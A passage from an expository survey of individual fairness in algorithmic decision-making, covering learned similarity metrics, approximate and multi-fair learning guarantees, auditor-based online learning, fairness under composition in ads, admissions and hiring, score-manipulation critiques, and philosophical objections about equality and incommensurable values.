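Fleisher knew of no work on learned metrics that explicitly addressed implicit bias, but Ilvento had sketched a way to check for it in 2019. The system asks an arbiter whether a sensitive trait, such as race, should affect a particular comparison. If the arbiter says no, the system shows the same two people to other arbiters with the trait removed or changed. A different answer suggests that the trait influenced the judgment. Ilvento calls this far from a complete solution, and redundant encoding limits it further, since other features can still reveal the trait. But the check takes little work and gives the arbiters specific cases to discuss.

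Fleisher proposes using a group criterion alongside the metric. A bias too small to notice in any one pair may be obvious across thousands. If arbiters place every member of a minority 0.15 further from the majority than they should, the Earthmover distance between the groups will tend to grow, and a regulator can check this. The regulator would still have to find out whether the arbiters or the groups' real circumstances had caused the gap. Fleisher concludes only that a metric built from arbiters' answers shouldn't be the sole test of fairness, not that researchers should stop consulting arbiters.

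### A metric learned by another algorithm

A regulator who distrusts human judges could have a program find which traits best predict repayment, and count two people as similar if they match on those traits. Eva objects that this uses one predictive algorithm to test another. If the second algorithm has to be fair too, testing it with the Lipschitz condition requires another metric, and so on without end. If it has to pass some different test, it is unclear why that test wouldn't do for the first algorithm. If it needs no test, the regulator is assuming it is fair without checking.

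In the records from the self-fulfilling prophecy, every borrower from group A repaid and every borrower from group B defaulted. In practice, a program trained on those records would treat whatever distinguishes the groups as a predictor of repayment and place the groups far apart. The lender could then refuse everyone in B without violating the condition.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to Dwork and colleagues, who wanted machine learning mainly for distances within a group and human insight for distances between groups. Ilvento's arbiters end the regress differently, because their judgements don't come from an algorithm, but this brings back the problem of shared bias. A public metric also has an advantage over a lending model, because anyone can point to two applicants and dispute the distance between them. Eva's argument shows that a learned metric needs some outside check, but it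 doesn't show that every such check would be inadequate.

Eva's other objection would hold even if the learning algorithm were perfectly fair. Several models often predict an outcome equally well while relying on different traits, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Suppose one model predicts repayment from payment history and another, equally accurate, from income and time in the same job. Two applicants with identical payment histories and different incomes might be 0.02 apart on the first model's metric and 0.4 apart on the second's. A bank that gives them chances of 0.9 and 0.7 of a loan violates the condition under the first metric and satisfies it under the second, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either metric. Eva thinks it unrealistic to expect people to choose between such metrics reliably, and prefers to compare groups by their base rates, which requires no distances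 between individuals.

A cautious regulator could use the smaller distance for every pair, as Ilvento suggests for arbiters who differ slightly. The bank would then have to keep the two applicants' chances within 0.02 of each other, and its rule would be fair under both metrics. But each additional model can only shrink the distances. With enough models, nearly everyone is close to someone who is close to someone else, and the bank can hardly distinguish between applicants.

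The remaining option is to pick one metric and defend the choice in public, roughly as Dwork and colleagues intended. Eva asks for a principled procedure for determining the right metric for every task. Legislatures set driving ages without such a procedure, but they can explain why they chose 17 and not 25. A regulator who chose payment history over income would owe the refused applicant a similar explanation.

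## Applying the rule to new people and to several decisions at once

The linear programme of Dwork and colleagues computes the chance of a loan for each person on a fixed list. It does not compute one for someone who applies the next day. It also covers only one decision, whereas people apply to several banks or colleges, and many institutions decide in stages.

If a bank knows the metric, it can add new applicants one at a time. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove that when all existing applicants satisfy the Lipschitz condition, there is always at least one permissible chance for the next person. The bank's three applicants A, B and C have chances of 1, 0.9 and 0.6. If a new applicant D is at a distance of 0.45 from A, 0.35 from B and 0.05 from C, D's chance can be anything from 0.55 to 0.65. But this means the chances given to early applicants limit those of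 later ones. The bank can't give D more than 0.65 even if D would be its best customer, and after 10,000 applicants it has to compare each new one with all of them.

Lenders normally learn a formula from past customers and apply it to anyone who applies for a loan. The formula may satisfy the condition for every pair of past customers and still violate it for other people. For example, if the sample contains nobody from a particular small village, a formula that refuses everyone from there will still look fair.

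### Tolerating a small share of unfair pairs

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, allow some exceptions. They call a rule h approximately metric-fair if, for two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population,

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α.

Here h(x) is x's chance of a yes, γ is a small difference allowed on top of a pair's distance, and α is the largest share of pairs that may exceed the distance plus γ. With α at 1% and γ at 0.05, the two people's chances must differ by no more than their distance plus five percentage points in at least 99% of pairs.

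Rothblum and Yona proved that this weaker requirement carries over from a sample to the population. If the random sample is large enough, any formula that is approximately fair on it is very probably almost as fair for everyone else, with α and γ each larger by a small margin. The sample size needed depends on how flexible the formulas are, not on the size of the population, and halving both margins takes sixteen times as many people. The guarantee holds for all the formulas under consideration at once, which matters because the bank chooses its formula after looking at the sample.

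This no longer protects every individual. If α is 1%, a bank can treat 0.5% of the population however it likes, because pairs that include at least one of those people make up just under 1% of all pairs. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that single individuals and small groups have no protection. Any group whose share of the population is much larger than α has some protection on average, and nobody has to name the group in advance, whereas the subgroup parity of Kearns and colleagues requires groups to be named in advance.

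Finding an accurate formula that meets the requirement is hard because the number of violating pairs jumps as the formula changes. Rothblum and Yona instead limit the average excess, which is the average amount by which the difference in a pair's chances exceeds the distance between them. If the average excess is at most α × γ, the difference in chances can exceed the distance by more than γ for at most a share α of pairs. With both at 0.1, the limit is 0.01. This approach allows efficient methods for two common kinds of formula, linear and logistic, although the time needed for a logistic formula grows exponentially with how sharply it separates good applicants from bad ones. The resulting formula is at least about as accurate as the best perfectly fair formula of the same kind.

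Without the tolerance, even an easy problem can become intractable. Suppose n yes-or-no facts describe each person, and the first fact alone determines who repays. Under one metric, everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, so the bank can follow the first fact and make no errors. Under another, each good payer has a partner at distance 0 who will default, and all other distances are 1. A perfectly fair rule must treat partners alike, so it is wrong half the time. Rothblum and Yona built the two metrics so that no efficient program can tell them apart, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, an assumption behind most cryptography). An efficient program that must never violate the condition therefore has to guess almost at random under both metrics, even though a perfect rule exists under the first.

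These metrics are contrived, as they admit, and the result rules out only a method that works for every possible metric. But the same example also shows that the tolerance can allow widespread unfairness. Under the metric with secret partners, a rule that follows the first fact treats every person differently from her exact equal. With 30 facts, those pairs are only about one in a billion of all pairs, so the rule counts as approximately fair.

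### Sampled distances and average protection

Rothblum and Yona assume the bank knows the whole metric. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, by Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), needs only the distances for a random sample of pairs, which a panel of experts could supply. The experts' estimates can contain random errors, as long as the estimates are right on average.

Their requirement, metric multifairness, applies to comparison sets. A comparison set S is a collection of pairs of people, such as every pairing of a well-qualified member of one ethnic group with a well-qualified member of another. The regulator chooses a family C of these sets, and for each S in C the rule f must satisfy

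average over S of |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ average over S of d(x, x′) + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. If C contained every single pair as a set of its own, this would be the Lipschitz condition again with a little slack. But a small sample reveals nothing about most single pairs, so each set has to contain a reasonable share of all pairs.

Suppose a set contains four pairs of applicants, each pair at a distance of 0.1, and τ is zero. The bank gives both applicants the same chance in three of the pairs, and gives chances of 0.9 and 0.5 in the fourth. The average difference is 0.1, so the bank passes. Under the original rule, the applicant with the 0.5 chance could complain that a very similar applicant was treated far better. Under this rule she can't, because the bank's equal treatment of the six people in the other pairs lowers the average enough for it to pass.

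Individuals still have some protection when a set contains mostly similar people. If the average distance in a set is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, the average difference in chances is at most 0.03. At least 90% of the pairs must have chances within 0.3 of each other, and at least half must be within 0.06. The guarantee doesn't show which pairs fall outside these limits.

The choice of C therefore matters. Kim and colleagues describe two populations, P and Q, where P has better credit overall. If the only comparison set pairs all of P with all of Q, the average distance is large, so a bank may favour even the unqualified members of P over the qualified members of Q. To prevent this, C must include a set that pairs the qualified members of P with those of Q. Since nobody knows in advance which sets will contain similar people, Kim and colleagues recommend making C very large, for example by including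 every set that a short combination of recorded traits can define.

The family of sets can be large because the number of sampled distances needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. Going from a thousand sets to a million roughly doubles the number of distances needed. Kim and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better, so a regulator can't cover every large set of pairs from a small sample. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the program has to keep searching the family for a set that the current rule violates. The search is fast only if the sets are simple enough for a learning program to find.

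### An auditor who points to unfair pairs

Experts who can't put a number on similarity may still recognise unfair treatment. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that relies on an auditor with this ability. In each round, a bank sees a few applicants and assigns each a chance of getting a loan. The auditor then reports every pair whose chances differ by more than he thinks their similarity allows, without saying by how much. The bank has to learn from experience which applicants are profitable and which differences the auditor will object to.

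There are two measures of its success. One is the number of violations. The other is regret, which is how much less the bank earns over T rounds than it would have earned with the best fair rule. Gillen and colleagues proved that regret grows roughly with √T, so a hundred times as many rounds produce about ten times the regret, and the loss per round shrinks towards zero. For any fixed size of violation, they also put a limit on the number of rounds with larger violations that doesn't depend on T at all. A bank that uses their method would make a limited number of serious mistakes however long it stayed in business. (To achieve the √T regret, the method has to count violations as small as 1/T, and the limit then grows with the logarithm of T.)

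These results depend on three strong assumptions. An applicant's expected profit must be a weighted sum of her recorded traits. The auditor's distance must be a Mahalanobis distance, which is straight-line distance after a fixed stretching and rotation of the data. The auditor must also find every violation.

Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, dropped all three assumptions. Their auditor names only one unfair pair per round, if there is one. The auditor's sense of distance can take any form, violate the triangle inequality and change from round to round. The method converts the problem into ordinary online learning without a fairness rule, for which good algorithms already exist. Both the regret and the number of rounds with a violation grow roughly with √T.

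If the applicants are a random sample from a fixed population, the average of all the rules the bank used over T rounds is also approximately fair to new people. Both the share of violating pairs and the extra slack shrink slowly, in proportion to 1/T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, both fall to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and to 0.01 after 100 million. A human auditor could not review that many rounds, so this result is more useful as proof that such learning is possible than as a plan for a regulator.

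The bank in this model also learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which real lenders don't. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) covers the case where the bank sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. Over T rounds, its method's regret grows as T^(2/3) and its violations as T^(5/6). With 64 times as many rounds, regret grows 16-fold and violations 32-fold, so violations per round only halve. When the bank sees all outcomes, regret grows as √T and violations as T^(3/4), with far less computation per round than earlier methods.

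The same paper lets several auditors judge each round. A regulator can combine their objections by majority vote, by treating a single objection as enough, or by any other rule under which an extra objection never turns a violation into a non-violation. Bechavod proved that, for each pair, any such panel behaves like one suitably chosen auditor, so the guarantees for one auditor still apply. If the panel shares a bias, it will pass that bias on, just as it would when estimating distances.

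All of these methods compare people only within a round. If a bank refuses someone in March and accepts her exact equal in April, the auditor reports no violation. Gillen and colleagues defend this because a bank that had to stay consistent with its earliest guesses could never improve. They note that requiring consistency across rounds would make it impossible to achieve both low regret and few violations. That is a good reason for the bank, but the March applicant was still refused because the bank had not yet learned to judge applicants like her.

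### Training against irrelevant changes

A developer who knows which differences should not matter can test directly whether they affect decisions. In a classic study of hiring, researchers sent out résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, to see whether employers responded differently. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) turned this test into a training method called SenSR.

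The method needs a metric that ignores sensitive directions in the data, such as the direction that separates typically male from typically female résumés. For each training example, the program searches for an altered version on which the model does worst. It can change the example freely along a sensitive direction, but other changes must stay within a small limit. The program then trains the model on the altered versions and repeats the search. A model that relied on sex would do badly on them, so it gradually learns to rely on other information.

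Yurochkin and colleagues illustrate this with a majority and a minority whose data differ mainly in horizontal position. Ordinary training fits the majority and does badly on the minority. After training with SenSR, the model's predictions no longer depend on horizontal position, and it treats the groups identically. In the income tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, SenSR also made predictions vary much less when sex or race changed, but it reduced accuracy somewhat.

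SenSR compares the model's output for each altered example with the original example's recorded outcome, whereas the Lipschitz condition compares the outputs for two similar people with each other. SenSR therefore requires accuracy as well as consistency. It also measures violations only in total. If the average error on 1,000 résumés rises by 0.03 when the program alters them, the model's predictions may be slightly worse for every résumé, or completely wrong for 30 of them.

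Yurochkin and colleagues proved that if some model is accurate even on the worst alterations, the method will find a model that is fair on this measure, up to an error that shrinks with more data. An inaccurate metric adds another error, which more training examples don't remove. Sometimes no model meets the accuracy condition. If a man succeeded in a job and a comparable woman failed because her manager held her back, no model that treats them alike can match both recorded outcomes.

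### Asking a language model to be consistent

Developers can also give a finished language model the rule as an instruction. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from US medical examinations. They paired each question with the one whose text was most similar and gave both to the model together. They instructed it to score every answer option, to give similar scores to similar combinations of question and option, and to ignore traits such as age, sex and race unless they mattered clinically. When a question appeared in two pairs and got different answers, the model reviewed it again. Qwen3-14B answered 84% of the questions correctly with this method, compared with 68% when it was given one question at a time.

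This large gain is in accuracy on examination questions. The "individuals" that the prompt compares are combinations of a question and an option, and the experiment didn't measure whether patients who differ only in race or sex get the same answer. It also didn't test the fairness instruction separately from the pairing and the extra review. Seeing two nearly identical cases side by side might help a model even if the prompt didn't mention fairness. In one pair, two women aged 43 and 48 had the same liver damage after the same operation, and the right answer was the same for both.

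The Lipschitz condition is also only an instruction in the prompt. No step checks the model's scores against the distances, and Wang and colleagues report that the results are not always stable. To test individual fairness, researchers would change the patient's sex or race in each question, keep the relevant facts the same, and count how often the answer changed.

### Fair advertisers who compete

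Even a rule that is fair to everyone, including newcomers, can lead to unfair results when used alongside other rules. Dwork and Ilvento start with two advertisers who want the same space on a web page, one selling household goods and the other recruiting for a well-paid job. Each has its own metric, since people who are alike as job candidates may be very different as shoppers.

Suppose two visitors are equally qualified for the job, and one of them has just become a parent. The recruiter bids for each of them with a probability of 0.8. The household-goods advertiser bids for the parent with a probability of 0.7 and for the other visitor with a probability of 0.2. Its metric allows this difference because the two visitors are 0.5 apart under it. Both advertisers satisfy the Lipschitz condition. But if the household-goods advertiser always offers more money, the job advertisement appears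 only when that advertiser doesn't bid. The parent then sees the job advertisement with a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the other visitor sees it with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, a difference of 40 percentage points between two people at distance zero for the job.

Changing how the page settles competing bids won't solve this in general. Dwork and Ilvento proved that, for any method of choosing between the two advertisers and almost any pair of metrics, some advertisers that are fair separately will be unfair together. They also cite evidence that this happens in practice. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that advertisements for careers in science and technology, meant to be gender-neutral, reached men and women unevenly because some groups' attention was in high demand.

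One remedy is for the website to first pick an advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and then let that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, the chances in the example change as follows, in per cent.

| Method | Visitor | Job advertisement | Household goods | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bidder wins | New parent | 24 | 70 | 6 |
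| Highest bidder wins | Other visitor | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Random advertiser first | New parent | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Random advertiser first | Other visitor | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The two visitors now have equal chances of seeing the job, and the advertisers don't have to cooperate or change their own rules. However, as the last column shows, the space stays empty much more often, and the visitor who isn't a parent sees the job less often than before. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) reports an earlier proof that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. When advertisers compete harder for some users than for others, no mechanism can be fair in every category and also serve users well overall, and in some cases an unfair allocation would be better for every user. The paper instead proposes letting users select a few categories of advertisement and requiring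 fairness within each.

A dishonest employer can also use competition to steer people. Dwork and Ilvento imagine one that wants men for a technical job. It aggressively advertises a team management job to people whose résumés stress teamwork, who in this example are more often women. Those women then see the management advertisement instead of the technical one, although the employer has only one management post to fill.

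Group statistics can miss this kind of harm. Suppose a recruiter reaches 50 of 100 qualified men and wants to reach 50 of 100 qualified women. Half the women are new mothers, and a household-goods advertiser outbids the recruiter for all of them. If the recruiter raises its bids for women, it can reach the other 50. The job ad then reaches men and women at equal rates, but it reaches none of the new mothers. Subgroup parity would expose the problem if it covered mothers, but a recruiter often has no data on who is a parent and may not be allowed to collect any.

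### Repeated applications and decisions in stages

Someone who applies to several colleges usually needs only one acceptance. Dwork and Ilvento therefore ask whether the chance of getting into at least one college satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Suppose one student has a 0.5 chance at every college and another has a 0.01 chance, a gap of 0.49. If both apply to two colleges, their chances of getting into at least one are 0.75 and about 0.02, a gap of 0.73. With five applications each, the gap is about 0.92. It eventually closes as both chances approach 1, but that takes hundreds of applications, which few students submit.

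The problem disappears if every applicant has at least a 50% chance at each college. Students with a 90% and a 50% chance at each college have a 99% and a 75% chance of at least one place if they apply to two, so the gap shrinks from 40 to 24 percentage points. Students with the same chance at each college can still have very different chances of getting in somewhere if one can afford more application fees. With a 30% chance at each college, two applications give a 51% chance of at least one place, and five give 83%.

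In a pipeline, by contrast, the applicant must pass every stage. Suppose a firm has a résumé screen, a test and an interview, and two candidates pass each stage with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The metric allows a gap of 0.4 between them, so each stage is fair. But their chances of getting the job are 0.73 and 0.125, a gap of about 0.6. This can happen even when the chances of passing each stage are high. The theorem that protected people from the vendor's later choices doesn't apply here, because it covered a vendor that knew only a person's category, and each stage of a pipeline examines the candidate again.

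Fair decisions can also combine unfairly when they serve different purposes. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a university admits ten equally able students. Two have outside funding, and the other eight need some help with tuition. The aid office has a limited budget, so it offers each of the ten a full package with the same probability p. Both offices treat similar students alike, yet the two with outside funding can certainly attend, while each of the others can attend only with probability p. The offices have to agree on which outcome should be fair, and if they choose attendance, the combined result is unfair under a metric based on academic ability.

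Differential privacy handles repetition much better, because when several private analyses use the same database, the total loss of privacy is at most the sum of the separate losses. Fairness has no comparable total, since combining decisions can widen some gaps and narrow others, and a difference that is harmless under one task's metric may be very large under another's. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts of a system separately can't establish whether the whole is fair.

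### Choosing a fixed number of people

A firm with ten vacancies can't make a separate random draw for each applicant, because it might end up with four people or twenty. It could go through the applicants in order and stop when the posts are full, but then each applicant's chance depends on their place in the order. Suppose three identical applicants want one post, and the firm accepts each person it considers with a probability of 0.6, taking the last one automatically if the post is still open. The first applicant has a 0.6 chance of getting the post, the second 0.24 and the third 0.16. People with friends at the firm will tend to hear about the vacancy early and apply first.

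Dwork and Ilvento proved that this procedure is fair if the firm first shuffles the applicants into a random order and uses any fair rule to consider each person. The three identical applicants then each have a one-third chance. But the procedure can be a poor way to choose staff if the firm sets the chances of acceptance too low. If a firm has 100 applicants for ten posts and accepts each one it considers with a probability of only 0.01, it will usually have about nine posts open near the end of the list and fill them with whoever is left. This is still fair, since anyone could have been last.

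A firm that must answer each applicant immediately can still choose fairly if it knows how many people will apply. Dwork and Ilvento proved that no fair method exists if the firm doesn't know this and someone hostile may control the order of applicants. For example, a firm with one post has to accept the first applicant, because there may never be another, so an identical person who applies later has no chance.

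A quota can make it impossible to treat identical applicants alike, even with full information. Suppose a college must choose 20 students, at least half of them from group A, which has only 10 applicants. The other 50 applicants are in group B, and each person in A has five exact equals in B. The college has to take everyone in A, which leaves 10 places for the 50 people in B. Their average chance is 20%, so at least one of them has a chance at least 80 percentage points below that of an identical applicant in A.

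## Whether treating similar people similarly is enough for fairness

A bank or college could satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair of applicants, at every stage of its decisions, and still treat them badly. This is an objection if the condition is a definition of fairness, as Dwork and colleagues sometimes called it, because then every rule that satisfies the condition would be fair and every fair rule would satisfy it. Eva reads it more modestly, as a test that any fair rule must pass. On that reading, only a fair rule that failed the test would be an objection.

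### Rejecting everyone, or raising everyone's risk

Fleisher attacks the definition with two cases. The first is the college that rejects every applicant. In the second, a program scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, and similar defendants get similar scores. Its makers then raise everyone's score by the same large amount. Two defendants who had 0.30 and 0.35 now have 0.50 and 0.55. They are still 0.05 apart, so the condition still holds, but both look much more dangerous than they are. You can create more such cases by taking a rule that satisfies the condition and making everyone's outcome worse by the same amount, for no good reason.

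A defender of individual fairness can reply that these decisions are wrong but not unfair, because fairness concerns how people fare compared with one another. A defendant whose score rises along with everybody else's is treated unjustly but not unfairly. Fleisher doubts that injustice and unfairness can be separated so neatly. John Rawls held that justice is fairness, and on accounts like T. M. Scanlon's, fair treatment is treatment that nobody could reasonably reject. A rejected applicant could also call the college unfair without misusing the word. If the defender is right about the word, individual fairness becomes less useful, because it permits decisions that are plainly wrong.

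The appeal to Rawls settles little, since his theory concerns a society's basic institutions and not a college's admissions. The last point matters most, because an auditor who checks only the Lipschitz condition will miss the wrong done to the defendants, whatever people call it.

Most group criteria also fail to detect these cases. A college that rejects everyone satisfies statistical parity and equalised odds, because its acceptance rate and its true and false positive rates are zero in every group. Raising every risk score by 0.2 leaves the gap between two groups' averages unchanged. The inflated scores do fail calibration, because if the original scores were accurate, only 30% of the people who now score 0.5 will reoffend. Calibration detects the error by comparing scores with what people actually do, and no comparison between people can replace that check. In the scheme of Dwork and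 colleagues, the vendor's loss function partly makes up for the lack of such a check, because a bank that refuses everyone earns nothing. But a company that sells risk scores to courts may lose nothing when its scores are too high.

### Shifting, reflecting and folding the scores

Someone can selectively hurt a particular group and still meet the condition that similar people be treated similarly. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, starts with scores that meet this condition and measures the difference in treatment between two people by the gap between their scores. Any change that never widens the gap between two scores then preserves the condition, whatever metric is used for similarity between people.

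One such change is a shift, which adds or subtracts the same amount from every score. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who scores at least 0.6, and many members of one group score between 0.6 and 0.65. If someone lowers every score by 0.1 but keeps the cutoff the same, those members all lose their loans. Räz concedes that whoever lowers the scores would probably lower the cutoff too, which would undo the harm. Another change is a reflection, which reverses the scale, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1 and 0.2 becomes 0.8. This also preserves the condition, but a bank that used the reversed scores would lend to the people it expects to default.

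The manipulator gives up less with a fold because it reverses only part of the scale. Folding the interval from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves every score below 0.5 unchanged, replaces each score x inside the interval with 1 − x, and subtracts 0.4 from every score above it. Then 0.52 becomes 0.48, 0.68 becomes 0.32 and 0.9 becomes 0.5. The people at 0.52 and 0.68 are still 0.16 apart, but in the opposite order. Those at 0.68 and 0.9 were 0.22 apart and are now 0.18 apart. No pair has moved further apart, so the condition still holds.

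The person at 0.52 loses 0.04, while the person at 0.68 loses 0.36 and everyone above 0.7 loses 0.4. People below 0.5 lose nothing and overtake many of the others. For example, someone at 0.45 now ranks above everyone who used to score between 0.55 and 0.85.

The fold hurts one group more than another if the groups have different scores. Suppose two groups of 100 people have the following scores.

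| Score before | Score after | People in A | People in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 40 | 0 |

Both groups average 0.56 before the fold. Afterwards, A averages 0.36 and B averages 0.45. A firm that interviews the 90 highest scorers would interview 60 people from A and 30 from B before the fold, but 20 from A and 70 from B after it.

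Räz's theorem about averages assumes that group A has at least as large a share of its members as group B at every score inside the interval, and that the two groups have equal shares above it. The second assumption can be relaxed slightly if A's surplus inside the interval is large enough, but it matters because the people with the highest scores lose the most. If 40 people in B scored 0.9 and only 50 scored 0.45, A would lose 0.20 on average and B would lose 0.19, so the manipulator would gain almost nothing. A related theorem, about how many pairs within each group change order, assumes that A has more people spread evenly across the interval and that the groups have identical scores just above and just below it.

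Together, the assumptions about averages imply that the share of A scoring above 0.5 is at least as large as the share of B that does. The fold is therefore an ineffective way to harm a group whose members mostly have low scores, because people below the interval lose nothing.

It also can't treat people with the same score differently, so the 10 people in B who scored 0.65 fall to 0.35 along with the 40 in A. Räz compares the fold to the self-fulfilling prophecy because it puts weaker members of a group ahead of stronger ones, but the fold does this in both groups. A manipulator who wants to hurt A must also be willing to hurt B's members in the interval and everyone above it. The condition therefore protects A well when the groups have similar scores and the manipulator wants to spare B.

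A regulator who also checks statistical parity will see the gap between the averages grow from zero to nine points. Checking whether the order of scores has changed would also expose the fold. Flattening is harder to notice. It gives everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 a score of 0.5 and lowers all higher scores by 0.2. A's average falls to 0.46 and B's to 0.505, so the gap is half as large as the fold's, and no one overtakes anyone else. Räz suggests that flattening might happen without malice when someone sorts scores into risk bands. Ordinary rounding would not preserve the condition, though, because it creates a jump at the edge of each band.

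These manipulations are possible because the condition sets a maximum difference between people's chances but no minimum. Eva describes an inverse condition, which requires two people's treatment to differ by at least the distance between them, and finds it just as compelling. For example, it would be plainly unfair to predict that women reoffend about as often as men if they reoffend much less.

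Imposing both conditions would make the difference in treatment exactly equal to the distance. This would rule out folding, flattening and rejecting everyone (unless everyone is at distance zero), but it would still permit shifts and reflections. Exact equality is also impossible for most yes-or-no decisions. Suppose three applicants are each 0.3 from the other two. If two of them have chances of acceptance of 0.4 and 0.7, no chance for the third is exactly 0.3 from both. Adding a check on order or on group averages is more practical.

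In a 2022 draft of *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz proposed an ideal that leaves no room for manipulation. It specifies the right probabilities for each person, taking into account everything that matters morally, and must be worked out again whenever someone new arrives. Räz called this Leibniz fairness, after the philosopher who held that ours is the best of all possible worlds. It can't be used to detect whether a given rule is fair, because it is simply the list of right answers, and anyone who had that list wouldn't need to compare people.

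### Who counts as alike

The legal scholar Peter Westen made a similar complaint about equality in general in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that "treat likes alike" has no content until outside values determine which people and which treatments are alike, and that once those values are supplied, the principle is superfluous. If a bank accepts that everyone with five years of punctual payments should get a loan, it should already lend to any two such applicants, and a further instruction to treat them alike adds nothing. Westen thought that talk of equality caused confusion and logical errors and that people should give it up.

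Fleisher applies the argument to algorithms using two imaginary universities. The first trains its software on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The software accurately picks students who will graduate, get good grades and find work, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The second university adds points to Black applicants' test scores, partly to offset possible bias in the test.

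Suppose one university gives a white applicant with a score of 1400 a 0.8 chance of admission and a Black applicant with the same record a 0.5 chance. Another gives a Black applicant with a score of 1250 a 0.8 chance and a white applicant with the same score a 0.5 chance. Each university can satisfy the condition that similar people be treated similarly by choosing a metric that puts its own two applicants 0.3 apart. Fleisher expects even opponents of affirmative action to find the first university worse, but the condition is no help in explaining why. Explaining that takes a moral judgement about when race may count, which has to be made before the metric is chosen.

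The condition that similar people be treated similarly forbids nothing if the metric places people far enough apart. Räz imagines describing each person in such detail, with fingerprints or a full DNA sequence, that no two people match. If the metric puts any two different people at distance 1, every possible rule satisfies the condition, including one that rejects every Black woman. If the metric instead puts everyone at distance zero, the condition requires treating everyone the same.

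Defining similarity by real outcomes doesn't fully remove the problem. Räz considers a version in which people count as similar only if they have exactly the same chance of, say, repaying a loan. With detailed data, hardly anyone matches exactly, so a bank could accept someone with a 72% chance and refuse someone with a 71% chance. A metric that grows gradually with the difference would prevent this, but somebody has to choose how fast it grows.

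Several legal scholars have disputed the charge that equality is an empty idea. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, answered two of them, Chemerinsky and D'Amato, who held that equality has moral content of its own. Peters takes a position in between, accepting that the traditional principle is a tautology, since it amounts to saying that people entitled to equal treatment are entitled to equal treatment. But Peters also identifies a principle that is not a tautology, that one person's treatment is itself a reason for treating another person the same way.

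The Lipschitz condition resembles this second principle. Once a bank has set one applicant's chance of a loan, it must give a similar applicant a similar chance, but the condition doesn't determine what either chance should be. Westen's claim that equality becomes superfluous therefore holds only if the decision-maker already knows what chance each applicant deserves, and banks and colleges seldom do.

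Perry argues in *Precedent and Fairness* that fairness favours treating like cases alike only if that means treating them correctly. On this view, one person's treatment can be a reason to treat another the same way, but a mistake about the first is not a reason to repeat it. Perry is writing about courts that follow earlier decisions even when they believe those decisions were wrong. Perry argues that a court is in general as likely to be right today as it was in the earlier case, so following precedent is no less likely to produce a correct decision than deciding afresh, and it may also produce a fair one.

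Suppose a court is right 70% of the time and hears two similar cases. If it decides the second independently, it gets both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If it copies its first decision, it gets both right 70% of the time and both wrong 30% of the time. The expected number of correct decisions is 1.4 either way, but copying makes it more likely that both people get what they should. On this view, the college that rejects everyone is no fairer for treating its able applicants alike, because it treats them all wrongly.

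Defenders of the metric have another reply, which Fleisher finds promising. They can concede that moral judgements come first and say that the metric brings those judgements together, so that people can then use the condition to find violations. Zhao and Ng make the same concession when they write that individual fairness can be applied only once someone has specified a meaningful way to compare people.

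Collecting judgements can also produce new information, because two applicants' distances from a third limit how differently a college may treat them, even if nobody has compared the two directly. And if the metric is public, the first of Fleisher's universities would have to disclose that it places two applicants with identical records 0.3 apart because of race alone. The condition would not stop the university from doing this, but critics would have an explicit statement to challenge, which they would not get from a trained model.

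Given this reply, the condition can still be used as a tool, but it can't define fairness, because anyone who uses it must already have a view about what is fair. Räz agrees that institutions should make their choices about fairness explicit, but sees no reason they must express those choices as distances.

### Bridget and Claire

Fleisher argues that for many tasks the distances can't exist. In one example, an admissions committee wants to promote student success, intellectual achievement, diversity and a supportive community. Two candidates, Bridget and Claire, each have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won several science competitions. The committee can't decide between them. It then learns that Claire has retaken the test and scored 1320, but it still can't decide.

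That seems reasonable, but if the two had been exactly equally good, even a tiny improvement should have made Claire the better choice. When a small improvement doesn't settle a choice, philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening. Ruth Chang explains such cases by adding a fourth relation, parity, to better, worse and equally good. John Broome thinks it is vague which option is better. Fleisher's argument relies only on what the two explanations share, that the values involved have no common measure.

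To show the trouble for a metric, Fleisher adds an ideal applicant, Alice. Because the committee can't decide between Bridget and Claire, they must be equally far from Alice. Because the extra 20 points change nothing, Bridget and the improved Claire must also be equally far from her. But the improved Claire is clearly closer to Alice than the original one. Writing C for Claire with 1300 and C⁺ for Claire with 1320, this gives

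d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, C),
d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, C⁺),
d(Alice, C⁺) < d(Alice, C).

No numbers can satisfy all three.

It is a mistake to infer equal distances from indecision. The point of the case was that the committee can be undecided between two people who are not equally good, so its indecision doesn't show that they are equally far from the ideal. The committee could, arbitrarily but consistently, put Bridget at 0.200 from Alice, Claire at 0.210 and the improved Claire at 0.205.

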